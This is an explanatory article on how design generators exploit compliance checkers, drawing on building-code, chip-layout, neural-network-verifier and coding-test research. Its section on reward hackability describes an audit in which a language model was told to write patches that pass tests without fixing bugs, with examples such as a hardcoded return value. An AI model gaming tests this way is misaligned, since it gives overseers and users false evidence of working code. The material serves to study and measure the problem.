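# Goodhart exploitation of compliance checkers by design generators

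## Background: a design generator and a separate compliance checker

A design generator is a program that proposes designs, such as a building frame, a machine part, a circuit or another program, and searches for ones that score well on cost or performance. A compliance checker is a separate procedure that accepts or rejects each design against a building code, a technical standard or a suite of tests. Engineers pair the two because a search for low cost does not by itself keep designs within the code. However, every checker accepts some designs it should reject, and a strong search for low-cost accepted designs finds these far more often than ordinary design work does. Here, Goodhart exploitation, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, means that a search against a checker yields designs that pass because of the checker's errors, whether or not this was intended.

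Design generators are older than language models. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) trace their history in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*. Their account begins with genetic algorithms, which vary a population of designs and keep the better ones. It then moves to neural networks that draw wall layouts directly, and ends with the large language models of the past two years.

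Suppose a generator designs a reinforced-concrete frame for a small office building. It chooses the width and depth of every column and beam, the grade of concrete and the amount of steel, and its score is the cost of the materials. *A competitive comparison of different types of evolutionary algorithms* (2009) gives a similar formula for a concrete beam, which adds the cost of the concrete (volume times price), the cost of the steel (weight times price) and a penalty for each limit in Eurocode 2, the European concrete standard, that the beam breaks. The rule for the office frame is stricter, because a frame that the checker rejects does not count, however cheap it is. If c(x) is the cost of frame x, and A(x) equals 1 when the checker accepts it and 0 when it does not, the generator's task is to minimise c(x) subject to A(x) = 1.

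The owner and the public want a frame that stands, stays stiff and survives an earthquake. Let T(x) equal 1 when frame x actually does all three. T is the true requirement, but it is not part of the generator's task.

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system very close to this example. A language model proposes changes to a building, and a deterministic physics engine alone decides whether the result meets the code. The goal is to find the accepted design that uses the least concrete. The test set contains 3,577 buildings under six families of building codes, including Chinese, European, American and Japanese codes.

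### How automated compliance checking works

For most of the history of building regulation, senior professionals checked designs by reading drawings. Automated compliance checking hands part of that work to software, which reads a building information model, a digital model that stores each wall, door and beam as an object with a shape and a list of properties. *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (Madireddy, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into four steps. First, someone interprets the written rule and turns it into a form that a computer can execute. Second, someone prepares the building model by filling in missing data and correcting wrong entries. The software then runs the rule on the model, and finally it reports the violations. Rule interpretation is the hardest step, since codes are ambiguous, refer to one another and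 change often. A few American city permitting departments already accept reports from one of these tools, SMARTreview.

Unlike a checker that only measures doors and corridors, a structural checker must first work out how the structure behaves. The checker that Luo and colleagues use passes each design to a finite-element program, which divides the structure into small pieces and computes the forces and deflections in each. The checker then compares the results with limits. In a frame, for instance, deflection may not exceed 1/300 of the span, and stress may not exceed the material's design strength. The checker outputs a list of violations, each with the computed value, the limit and the excess.

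Programmers used to write compliance rules into the software by hand, which made the rules slow to update and hard for outsiders to inspect. Language models now write many of them. Madireddy and colleagues had several language models, including GPT and Claude, turn passages of building code into Python scripts that run inside Revit, a common program for modeling buildings. They tried the scripts on a house and an office building.

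*ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is a more elaborate system that generates a complete checking program for each rule. Experts supply a plain description of the rule's logic and a building model on which they have marked the correct verdicts. One language-model agent plans the program, another writes it, and a third runs it on the marked model and reports the mistakes. The agents repeat the writing and testing until the program agrees with the experts on every element, up to a limit of 30 rounds.

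The program can return five verdicts. PASS and FAIL show whether an element complies with the rule. NA marks an element that is exempt from the rule, ALERT marks a fault in the building model that someone must fix first, and MANUAL_CHECK sends the case to a person.

One of the ten rules that Anand and colleagues tried requires every parking space to be at least 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long. Before measuring a space, the checker handles special cases. It gives an ALERT for a space with an unrecognised type, exempts a space on level 1 or above, and refers a space 10 metres or more in either direction to a person, since it is probably a modelling error. The checker can then get the dimensions in several ways. It can read the width recorded in the model, which may be out of date. It can project the space onto the floor and measure the outline, which fails if the designer drew only painted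 lines with no enclosed area. It can also fit the smallest rectangle around the space, which gives the wrong result when the space is skewed. Anand and colleagues compare four such methods, and none handles a space with a column protruding into it.

On a second building model, which the agents never saw, the best version of the system agreed with the experts on 97.6% of elements. That score was for GPT-5.5, the strongest language model Anand and colleagues tried. DeepSeek-v4-flash, an open model that an organisation can run on its own servers, reached 95.4%, while a compressed model on a single desktop machine reached only 55.6%. The measure is fair in that it counts an element the checker overlooks as an error. But the scores are for the best-scoring version of each program, and they are somewhat too high if Anand and colleagues chose that version by its result on the second building model.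 Even if the 97.6% is accurate, the program and the experts disagree on about one element in forty.

### Why keep the checker outside the designer

A designer could in principle contain the building code and judge its own work. Jiang and colleagues reject this as unreliable, arguing that the power to accept a building should rest with something that fluent text cannot sway. A separate checker also lets developers restrict the designer's knowledge to what it needs for physics and geometry. The designer needs to know the strength of concrete, the weight of a floor and the price of steel. It doesn't need to know how a building authority works, which sites an inspector tends to visit or what kind of report reassures a client, because the checker and the people who run it deal with all of that. The argument is that a designer without such knowledge has little to work with if its search ever favours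 misleading the people who approve its designs. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues try this restriction. Both use general-purpose language models, whose training text also covers institutions and people.

### Three ways in which verdicts shape designs

The checker is useful only if its verdicts affect the design, however strictly the two programs are kept apart. The verdicts reach the design in three ways.

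The simplest way to combine a generator with a checker is to produce many designs and keep the best one that passes. The generator might draw 10,000 office frames, of which the checker accepts 400, and return the cheapest of the 400. This does not train the generator. Luo and colleagues do the same on a small scale. When a design meets the code but scores poorly on a 100-point scale for safety, economy, efficiency and sustainability, the language model writes three alternatives, the finite-element program analyses each of them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

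A generator can also revise a design after each rejection. In Luo and colleagues' system, the language model receives a list of violations and an instruction for fixing them. For example, the list might show that the deflection is 21% over the limit, and the instruction might be to deepen the section or choose a stronger material. The model then submits a new design, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds. Luo and colleagues compare the direction and size of each excess to a gradient, which an optimiser uses to decide which way to move.

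Across their 44 test structures, selection and revision together raised the share of runs that ended with a compliant design from 56.8% to 98.6%. For frames, the hardest type, the share rose from zero to 93.3%. The designs also used about 5.8% less material, and the average of their lowest safety factors fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. Luo and colleagues attribute the lower safety factors to the removal of surplus material, which is plausible at margins this large. Still, a leaner design leaves less room for a mistake in the checker. The 98.6% is also based on that checker's verdicts, so it shows that the loop is good at finding designs the checker accepts, but not how many of those designs are sound.

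Jiang and colleagues pass less information back, and their search shows more plainly that revision ends at designs that only just pass. The system varies only the width of the columns, which can take 45 values from 30 centimetres to 2.5 metres. It tests the widest column first in the physics engine. If that passes, the system repeatedly halves the range until it finds the narrowest column that passes, which is also the cheapest because concrete volume grows with width. If even the widest column fails, the language model makes one larger change, such as adding a wall or switching to a different structural system, and the search starts again. The whole procedure can run the engine at most 15 times. Jiang and colleagues assume that wider columns never make the result worse. If that holds, the final design would fail with columns 5 centimetres narrower, unless they are already the narrowest allowed.

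Training changes the generator itself. The generator proposes a design and receives a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if it does not. A learning algorithm then adjusts the generator's internal parameters to make designs like the rewarded ones more likely. After many thousands of repetitions, the generator produces acceptable designs at the first attempt, even for buildings that were not in its training. Luo and colleagues mention a system of this general kind, trained by reinforcement learning with physics built in, that designs economical steel frames within seconds. Jiang and colleagues borrow the term "verifiable outcome reward" from language model training for their own accept-or-reject signal, but they use the signal only to steer each search and do not change the language model. The checker's influence on a trained generator, including the effects of any checker errors,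 carries over to every later design, whereas in selection and revision it ends with the current building.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry about selecting on a measure comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, lists his *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience* as the first paper to refer to the law.

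Goodhart later described his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, in an account reproduced in *Goodhart's law* (2018). The version most people now quote is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about the auditing of British universities in *Improving ratings* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

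For the office frame, the regularity is that frames the checker accepts are usually sound. Suppose a checker has served a city for ten years and nearly every frame it accepted has turned out well. Engineers drew those frames, trying to make buildings stand, and submitted them to the checker at the end. The record therefore owes as much to the engineers' habits as to the checker's tests. A generator that searches for the cheapest accepted frame doesn't follow those habits and may submit frames that no engineer would draw. The ten-year record can't be used to predict whether those frames will be sound if the checker accepts them.

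Taken literally, Strathern's wording is too strong for this case. A checker that tested the true requirement without error would remain a good measure under any amount of search. The problem comes from a real checker's errors, which are of two kinds.

A false acceptance occurs when the checker passes a design that violates the true requirement (A(x) = 1 but T(x) = 0). The experiments of Jiang and colleagues contain a clear case, if the written code is taken as the standard. The code requires the clear span of a beam to be at least four times its depth, but in the main experiments the physics engine did not test this clause during the search. With one of the four language models, only 50.84% of the designs that the engine accepted satisfied the clause. The search tended to thicken the columns first, which shortens the clear span of the beams between them.

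A false rejection occurs when the checker rejects a sound design. It costs money, because the generator must find another frame and may settle on a more expensive one, but it puts nobody in danger. The generator never returns a design that the checker has rejected, so of the two kinds of mistake, only false acceptances show up among the finished buildings.

False acceptances can be counted as a share of all unsound designs or as a share of all accepted designs. Suppose a checker receives 1,000 frames, 900 sound and 100 unsound, and accepts all the sound ones and 5 unsound ones. It has accepted 5% of the unsound frames, but only about 0.6% of the frames it accepted are unsound (5 out of 905). The owner of a building cares about the second figure, which depends on the frames the generator sends as well as on the checker.

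Search pressure is how strongly the whole process selects the final design for its score and its acceptance. The number of candidates tried is a convenient measure of it, though rounds of revision and training steps also add to it. An engineer who sketches two schemes and submits the better one applies very little search pressure, while an optimiser that works through 10,000 frames applies a great deal. Jiang and colleagues varied search pressure directly by running the same language model and physics engine on the same 130 buildings at rising levels of effort. The engine accepted 3.85% of the designs at the lowest level, 73.85% at the next and 91.54% at the third.

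## What can be wrong with a compliance checker

False acceptances, the checker errors that show up in finished buildings, have five main sources. The written rule may fail to serve its purpose, the programmer may encode it wrongly, the tests may cover too few conditions, the physical model may be too simple, or the software may contain a bug. Each source needs its own fix, since debugging the software, for example, won't correct a rule that requires the wrong thing.

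### The rule misses its purpose

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. Before a layout goes to the factory, software runs a design-rule check, which compares the layout's shapes with geometric limits such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between two wires. These limits are meant to ensure that the chip prints correctly, but a layout can satisfy all of them and still contain a lithography weak point, a small arrangement of shapes that the factory has trouble printing. *An Automated System for Checking Lithography Friendliness of Standard Cells* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how such weak points arise in layouts at the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries.

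Width and spacing limits mostly test one shape or one gap at a time, but printing depends on the whole neighbourhood of shapes. Engineers assemble digital circuits from small ready-made blocks called standard cells. A cell with no weak point can develop one when it is placed directly beside another cell, or when the routing software adds wires near its pins. Wires can also form a weak point by themselves.

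To find the worst cells, Tseng and colleagues took a library of 832 cells, placed 800 copies of each in a test layout and used a commercial tool to add the wires. They then searched the result for three known weak patterns. For the worst cell, 47.3% of the copies overlapped a weak point, though this somewhat overstates the cell's own contribution because it includes weak points in wires that merely pass over the cell. Redesigning the six worst cells, which made up only 0.75% of the copies, removed 15% of the layout's weak points. Tseng and colleagues don't report whether this layout passed the design-rule check, so their figures don't show how many weak points the check missed. Searching for known patterns is a better test than the geometric limits alone, but it still misses any weak pattern that nobody has listed.

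### The rule is encoded wrongly

A good rule can lose some of its conditions when someone turns it into software. In *ARCEAK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write checking programs for the Chinese code on automatic fire alarms. The language model first lists the objects a rule mentions and the limits on them, then outlines the program with a place for every requirement, and finally fills in the outline. Chen and colleagues ran the programs on twenty single-room models containing both compliant and non-compliant parts.

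The outlines covered every requirement in the rules. But even when GPT-4's instructions included a worked example, only 24% of its programs had correct logic, and only 10% gave the right results on the test rooms. An auditor who checked only that the program had a place for each requirement would have found nothing missing.

Long rules caused the most trouble. Rule 6.2.2 has more than 1,000 words and depends on more than ten variables, with nested ranges of values. Without the list of objects and limits, the language model wrote one simple condition that ignored the differences between types of detector. The list helped, but even GPT-4 sometimes left out part of the logic.

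Suppose a rule lets one smoke detector cover up to 80 square metres of floor, but one heat detector only 30. A checker that applies the 80-square-metre limit to both types will pass a 70-square-metre room with a single heat detector. If heat detectors are cheaper, a search for the lowest-cost design will quickly find such layouts.

Some omissions cause false rejections instead. Some of GPT-4's programs looked for obstructions around a detector without first excluding the floor the detector stood on. Such a program may treat the floor as an obstruction and reject a compliant room. The room's designer will probably complain, and someone will correct the program. Nobody complains when a program passes a non-compliant room, so user complaints tend to lead to fixes for false rejections but not for false acceptances.

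Anand and colleagues obtained 97.6% agreement with experts using GPT-5.5, which shows how much encoding has improved since older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But a test on an expert-marked building can expose a missing condition only if that building contains a case in which the condition matters.

### The tests cover too few conditions

Some checkers apply the right standard but only under a few conditions. A structural checker might test a frame for wind from the north and the east but never for wind blowing diagonally across the building. In software, the checker is usually a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. The program can do anything on other inputs and still pass.

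Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often test suites accept wrong programs. The audit mainly covered SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. In each task, a coding model must write a patch (a small change to the project's code) that makes the tests pass. Rajan judged correctness against the reference fix that comes with each task.

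Rajan took 49 tasks from the astronomy library astropy and the web framework Django. For each task, Rajan gave an attacking language model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and told it to write up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches in which the attacker expressed high confidence and discarded any that merely copied the reference fix. For each remaining patch, another language model wrote a short program that ran the patched code and the reference code on 6 to 12 further inputs. Rajan called a task hackable if a patch passed the tests but gave a different result from the reference on at least one of these inputs.

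| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the difference appears on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference fix (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the accepted patches are plainly wrong. One patch, for a Django bug in web responses built from binary data, returned the fixed text "memoryview" whatever the data was. Another patch configured a secure database connection only when the certificate file had the name used in the test.

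Other patches are harder to judge, because a patch can differ from the reference and still be a reasonable fix. A person who read the passing patches from Claude Sonnet 4 found clear hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%), fewer than the 11 tasks behind the 22.4% rate. Comparing patches with the reference fix was still useful, because the first version of the audit, in June 2026, counted 14 tasks (28.6%) as "hackable", including three where the only passing patches were the reference fix itself.

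Rajan also tried R2E-Gym, a set of tasks for training coding models, and found between 2 and 4 hackable tasks among the 16 that gave a usable result. The range is wide because that run kept only excerpts of the attacker's files, so Rajan had to rely on the attacker's descriptions of some patches. Tests that accept wrong patches matter more in a training set, where each wrong patch that passes earns a reward. Both samples are too small to support a general rate for test suites, but they show that a carefully selected and reviewed set of tests can still let many wrong programs pass.

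### The physical model is idealised

A structural checker calculates the behaviour of a simplified model of the building. If the simplification is wrong, the verdict can be wrong even when the rule, the program and the arithmetic are all correct.

A beam of span L and bending stiffness EI carries a uniform load w per metre. The middle of the beam sags by wL⁴/(384EI) if the supports stop its ends from rotating, and by five times as much, 5wL⁴/(384EI), if the ends rotate freely. Real connections fall between the two. A checker might assume rigid ends and limit the sag to 1/300 of the span, the limit that Luo and colleagues use for frames.

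The checker's assumption that a beam's ends cannot rotate is harmless when an engineer draws a deep beam with a calculated sag of 1/2000 of the span. Even if the ends rotate freely, the beam will sag by only 1/400 of the span, which is within the limit of 1/300. A generator searching for the cheapest beam will reduce the depth until the calculated sag reaches 1/300, unless another limit stops it first. The real sag could then be as much as 1/60 of the span, five times the limit.

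Dividing a structure into finite elements introduces further simplifications. The best-known result is the checkerboard, a pattern of alternating solid and empty squares whose stiffness some finite-element models greatly overestimate.

### The checker has a bug

Some of the best evidence on checker bugs comes from programs that verify neural networks, because these programs are supposed to deliver mathematical proof. When a network sorts images into classes, a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can sometimes change the class. For a given image, a verifier tries to prove that the class will stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. A complete verifier is designed to either prove this claim or produce an image that breaks it. MIPVerify, a complete verifier, turns the question into a set of linear constraints and passes them to a general-purpose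 solver. If all the arithmetic is exact, the method is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false claim.

Computer arithmetic is not exact. The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10¹⁷ gives 10¹⁷, and then subtracting 10¹⁷ gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds the 1, the answer is 1.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a small network in which one unit adds a huge number, subtracts it and adds 1. The running network adds the 1 last, so the unit can switch on. In the solver's calculation, the 1 is lost to rounding and the unit appears to be off for every input. They tested the verifier MIPVerify on 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, and it gave the wrong answer every time.

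They then attached the unit as a hidden switch to a network that reads handwritten digits. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to its answer, so it reads a 3 as a 4. MIPVerify allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 and reported an error rate of 4.38%, the same as for the original network. The true rate was 100%, since a permitted change to one pixel turns on the switch in any image.

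Zombori and colleagues designed this network by hand to fool the verifier. Their result shows how large an error can be, but not whether a search would find one. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, left the network unchanged and searched for images. First they darkened an image until MIPVerify only just certified it, and dimming it by a further ten-millionth would lose the certificate. Next they used the verifier to find the permitted variation that came closest to the wrong class. Finally they made tiny random changes to that variation, keeping those that brought it closer still, until rounding errors in the running network made the network misclassify it.

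Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of two collections on five implementations of the network's arithmetic, for 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, they found a misclassified image after MIPVerify had certified that none could exist. A fast method for graphics processors, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82. The first step of Jia and Rinard's search closely resembles Jiang and colleagues' search for the narrowest column that passes. Both searches end at the limit of what the checker accepts, where a small numerical error is enough to make the verdict wrong. The failures Jia and Rinard found also have two causes. The solver rounds its own calculations, which is a fault in the checker, and it models the running network as if the network did no rounding, which is an idealisation.

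Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 round of an annual competition for verifiers. One verifier, Marabou, reported proofs for every problem in one set, and no competing program could find a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how Marabou used an outside solver. The organisers had no answer key for the hard problems, so they could test a proof only by comparing one verifier with another.

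Zhou and colleagues tested verifiers on cases whose correct answers they already knew. They trained 26 networks to misclassify 206 chosen images, while making those images hard to find by the usual search methods. A verifier that certifies one of these cases must have a bug. The test exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the team behind α,β-CROWN then proposed a version of the test for the competition.

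### Random error and persistent error

Suppose two checkers each pass 5% of the unsound frames they receive. The first makes random errors, so any unsound frame has a 5% chance of passing each time someone submits it. A tired inspector makes some errors of this kind, as does a language model that can give different verdicts on the same drawing. The second makes persistent errors. It passes the same 5% of unsound frames every time and rejects the rest. Testing each checker once on 1,000 unsound frames won't reveal the difference, because each will pass about 50.

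If the owner runs the check three times, the first checker passes an unsound frame every time with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The second still passes one in 20, however often the owner repeats the check. A generator can exploit random error by resubmitting a bad frame until it passes, but the owner can prevent this by treating the first rejection as final. Persistent error is more useful to a search, since a frame that passes because of a blind spot will pass again on the next project, and similar frames will probably pass too.

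All five sources mainly produce persistent error. A missing test is missing for every building, and a program with a wrong formula gives the same wrong answer each time it runs on the same design. Checkers written by language models are a partial exception, because a model asked to encode the same fire rule twice may leave out different conditions each time. But once a building authority installs one of these checkers, it leaves out the same conditions for every building it checks.

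Sometimes a checker's owner can turn persistent error into random error. Zombori and colleagues changed every weight in their digit-reading network by a random amount of up to one part in a billion. The network read digits as accurately as before, but the two huge numbers no longer cancelled exactly. In about half of the altered copies, the hidden switch stopped working. They then verified a copy in which it still worked, and MIPVerify exposed it on 98.3% of the test images. Since each alteration is random, the owner can repeat the check with new ones to make a miss as unlikely as needed. The method works because this attack depends on an exact cancellation, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible. The method would also do little for a rule with a missing condition, because moving a column by a millimetre does not add that condition to the rule.

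### Why average accuracy says little about searched designs

A checker's accuracy figure is an average over some collection of designs, and a generator does not pick from that collection at random.

Suppose a checker's only error is that it wrongly accepts frames with very slender corner columns, which make up one in 10,000 of the frames that engineers submit. A trial on 1,000 past projects has about a 90% chance of containing none of these frames, in which case the checker will appear perfect. But slender columns use less concrete, and if these are the cheapest frames that the checker accepts, a generator that searches thoroughly for the lowest cost will return one every time. The checker will then be wrong about every frame the generator returns, even though it is right about 99.99% of the engineers' frames. Safety requirements usually cost money to meet, so when a checker fails to test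 one, the designs that violate it are often cheaper than those that comply.

The digit-reading network is a real example of an average that misses the fault. Its accuracy on the standard test images was 98.11% both with and without the hidden switch, because the top-left pixel is black in every image in the collection. Pooling the results of several checkers can hide even more. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that general-purpose software verifiers gave wrong verdicts only 3% of the time on neural-network code, but most of their verdicts were "inconclusive". For two of the tools, at least a quarter of the definite verdicts were wrong, all of them false alarms. A third tool, PeSCo, returned about 17% wrong "safe" verdicts, and only this kind of mistake lets a bad design through.

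Rajan's audit allows a rough comparison between ordinary and searched designs on DeepSWE, a newer set of coding tasks. Among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, a strict review by language models confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to write wrong patches that would pass, it succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. The first rate is per patch and the second is per task, and both are minimums. Rajan notes that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs, using different models and a different standard of proof. The results from SWE-bench Verified are firmer because the tasks and tests stayed the same while the hackable share rose from 22.4% to 57.8% with a stronger attacking model. Rajan therefore recommends publishing such a rate only with the name of the attacker and the results of repeated runs. For a structural checker, the equivalent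 figure would be how often it accepts an unsound frame after a named optimiser has searched a stated number of candidates.

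## How a search for accepted designs collects the checker's errors

How soon a search finds a checker's errors depends mainly on how many of the generator's candidates comply and on how much money a violation saves. A few numbers for the office frame illustrate both effects.

### When few candidates comply

Suppose the frame is hard to design, so that only 1% of the generator's candidates meet the true requirement. The checker accepts 99% of the compliant frames and rejects 99% of the violating ones. Among 10,000 candidates, 100 comply, and the checker accepts 99 of them. The other 9,900 violate the requirement, and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of those, which is also 99. Half of the accepted frames therefore violate the requirement.

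Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let p be the share of candidates that comply, τ the probability that the checker accepts a compliant frame, and f the probability that it accepts a violating one. The share of violators among the accepted frames is

(1 − p)f / [τp + (1 − p)f].

If 1% of candidate frames comply (p = 0.01) and the checker accepts 99% of compliant frames (τ = 0.99) and 1% of violating ones (f = 0.01), violators make up 0.0099/0.0198, or half, of the accepted frames. If 90% of candidates comply, the same checker gives 0.001/0.892, or about 0.11%. To keep violators to 1% of accepted frames when only 1% of candidates comply, the checker could wrongly accept at most about one in 10,000 violating frames.

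In a search, false rejections increase the share of accepted frames that are unsound, whereas falsely rejecting a single sound frame submitted by an engineer only costs money. If the checker accepted only half of the compliant frames, the 10,000 candidates would yield 50 sound frames and 99 unsound ones.

To get this result, the generator only has to propose mostly bad frames and submit all of them, which engineers rarely do. The calculation doesn't involve cost or a clever search.

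### Resampling until something passes

The simplest system draws candidates until the checker accepts one, then returns it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that false acceptances limit this method's accuracy, however much computing power it uses. Extra attempts raise the chance that some design passes, but not the chance that a passing design is sound.

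Let a = τp be the chance that a candidate complies and passes, and let s = τp + (1 − p)f be the chance that it passes at all. The chance that N attempts end with a sound accepted frame is then

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

The factor in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N candidates passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the chance that a passing frame is sound, and it does not depend on N. When 1% of candidates are sound and the checker is right 99% of the time, a/s is one half.

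| Candidates tried | Chance of ending with a sound frame if the checker never accepts a violator | Chance if it accepts 1% of violators |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50.0% |

With ten candidates, the loss from false acceptances is less than half a percentage point. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that this loss is never more than the number of candidates times the average false-acceptance rate, so a checker looks nearly perfect when the search is short. An owner who tests a generator with ten candidates per building and then runs it with a thousand will see a problem that was almost invisible in the trial.

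The ceiling also means that more attempts can't always make up for a weaker generator. A better generator that gets 60% of its frames right at the first attempt, with no checker, beats this one with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues looked for this pattern in language models that write short programs. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of programming tasks that come with a few tests for each task and have extended versions with many more. The original tests served as the checker and the extended tests as the true requirement. Weaker models wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones more often than stronger models did. Even with unlimited attempts, several of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

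One of the false acceptances came from a task to return only the positive numbers in a list. The program did so, but it also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models produce more wrong programs that pass because they understand the tasks less well. That may be true, but part of the pattern follows from Bayes' rule alone. If two models' wrong programs pass equally often, the model that writes fewer correct programs will still have a larger share of wrong ones among those that pass.

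They also found that the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts. Each attempt is independent of the one before, but some tasks are harder than others, and a rejection is evidence that the task is a hard one. In their model of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Llama gets 87% of its attempts right on the easy tasks and 13% on the hard ones. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

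With these numbers, about 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. The share rises because a rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. The first rejection raises that probability from 42% to 83%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. When Stroebl and colleagues used real outputs and counted the harm of a wrong program as four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. For some other combinations of model and harm-to-benefit ratio, the best limit was much higher because the share of wrong programs rose more slowly, and they found no good explanation for the difference.

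*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics problems. The more attempts a language model needed before one passed, the more often human experts judged the passing solution to be wrong. By the same reasoning, a building frame that passes after 300 rejections deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first attempt, because the rejections suggest that sound frames are rare for that site.

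### Choosing the cheapest accepted design

A generator that minimises cost collects many frames that pass the checker and picks the cheapest. Even if only a tiny share of those frames passed in error, the one it picks can be almost certain to be among them.

Suppose 90% of the candidates comply and the checker is again right 99% of the time. Out of 100,000 candidates, it accepts 89,100 compliant frames and 100 violating ones, so violators are about 0.11% of the accepted frames. Suppose also that the accepted compliant frames cost between 100 and 120 thousand euros. Violating frames can leave out some concrete or steel, so let the accepted ones cost between 80 and 120 thousand. Within each range, every cost is equally likely.

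Half of the accepted violators then cost less than 100 thousand, which is cheaper than any compliant frame. The chance that a random accepted frame is one of these bargains is 50/89,200, or about 0.056%. If even one of the N accepted frames is a bargain, the cheapest frame must be a violator. The chance of that is at least

1 − (1 − 0.00056)^N.

| Accepted frames compared | Chance that the cheapest is a violator |
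|---|---|
| 100 | at least 5% |
| 1,000 | at least 43% |
| 10,000 | at least 99.6% |

The figures are lower bounds because they leave out cases where the cheapest design is a violator that costs more than 100 thousand, but these cases would add less than 0.06 percentage points.

The extra searching also saves almost nothing on compliant frames. The cheapest of 100 compliant frames costs about 100.2 thousand euros on average, and the cheapest of 10,000 costs about 100.002 thousand. But when the generator chooses from 10,000 accepted frames, the one it returns costs about 84 thousand on average. The owner sees a saving of 16%, nearly all of which comes from the checker's errors.

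A longer search can cancel the benefit of a better checker. If the checker accepts only 0.1% of violating frames instead of 1%, the chance of a violator at N = 10,000 falls from 99.6% to 43%. If the generator then searches ten times as long, the chance returns to 99.6%.

The calculation assumes that the accepted frames are independent draws, but frames from real generators often aren't. If all 10,000 candidates are small variations on one sound layout, the search may never reach one of the checker's errors, and the risk is lower than in the table. If the generator keeps revising its cheapest frame so far, the risk can be higher, because once it finds a violator that the checker accepts, similar frames will pass too. The argument depends on violations saving money, so that some accepted violators cost less than the cheapest compliant frame. The even spread of costs only simplifies the calculation.

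### Four mechanisms on one frame

The two calculations count errors regardless of cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which selecting on a measure weakens its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect the office frame.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. Suppose the checker's calculation of each frame's strength is sometimes a little too high and sometimes a little too low. The frames with the highest calculated strength will include many strong frames, but also many whose strength the checker has overestimated. A search for the cheapest frame that passes is affected in the same way. Frames that are slightly too weak will pass when the checker overestimates them, and the search will favor them because they are cheaper than frames that are strong enough.

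Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when someone picks the option with the highest of several unbiased estimates, that option will on average be worse than its estimate. If three frames are equally strong and the calculation's error has a standard deviation of 5%, the highest of the three estimates will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, or about 4%. The average overestimate rises to about 12.5% for the highest of 100 estimates and about 19% for the highest of 10,000. The calculation is unbiased for any single frame, so the whole overestimate comes from picking the highest estimate.

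Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, since an option often ranks first because it is better. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment among three options falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations. The original article gave 0.22 for this case, but *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced that figure to an error in the simulation and replaced it with 0.54.

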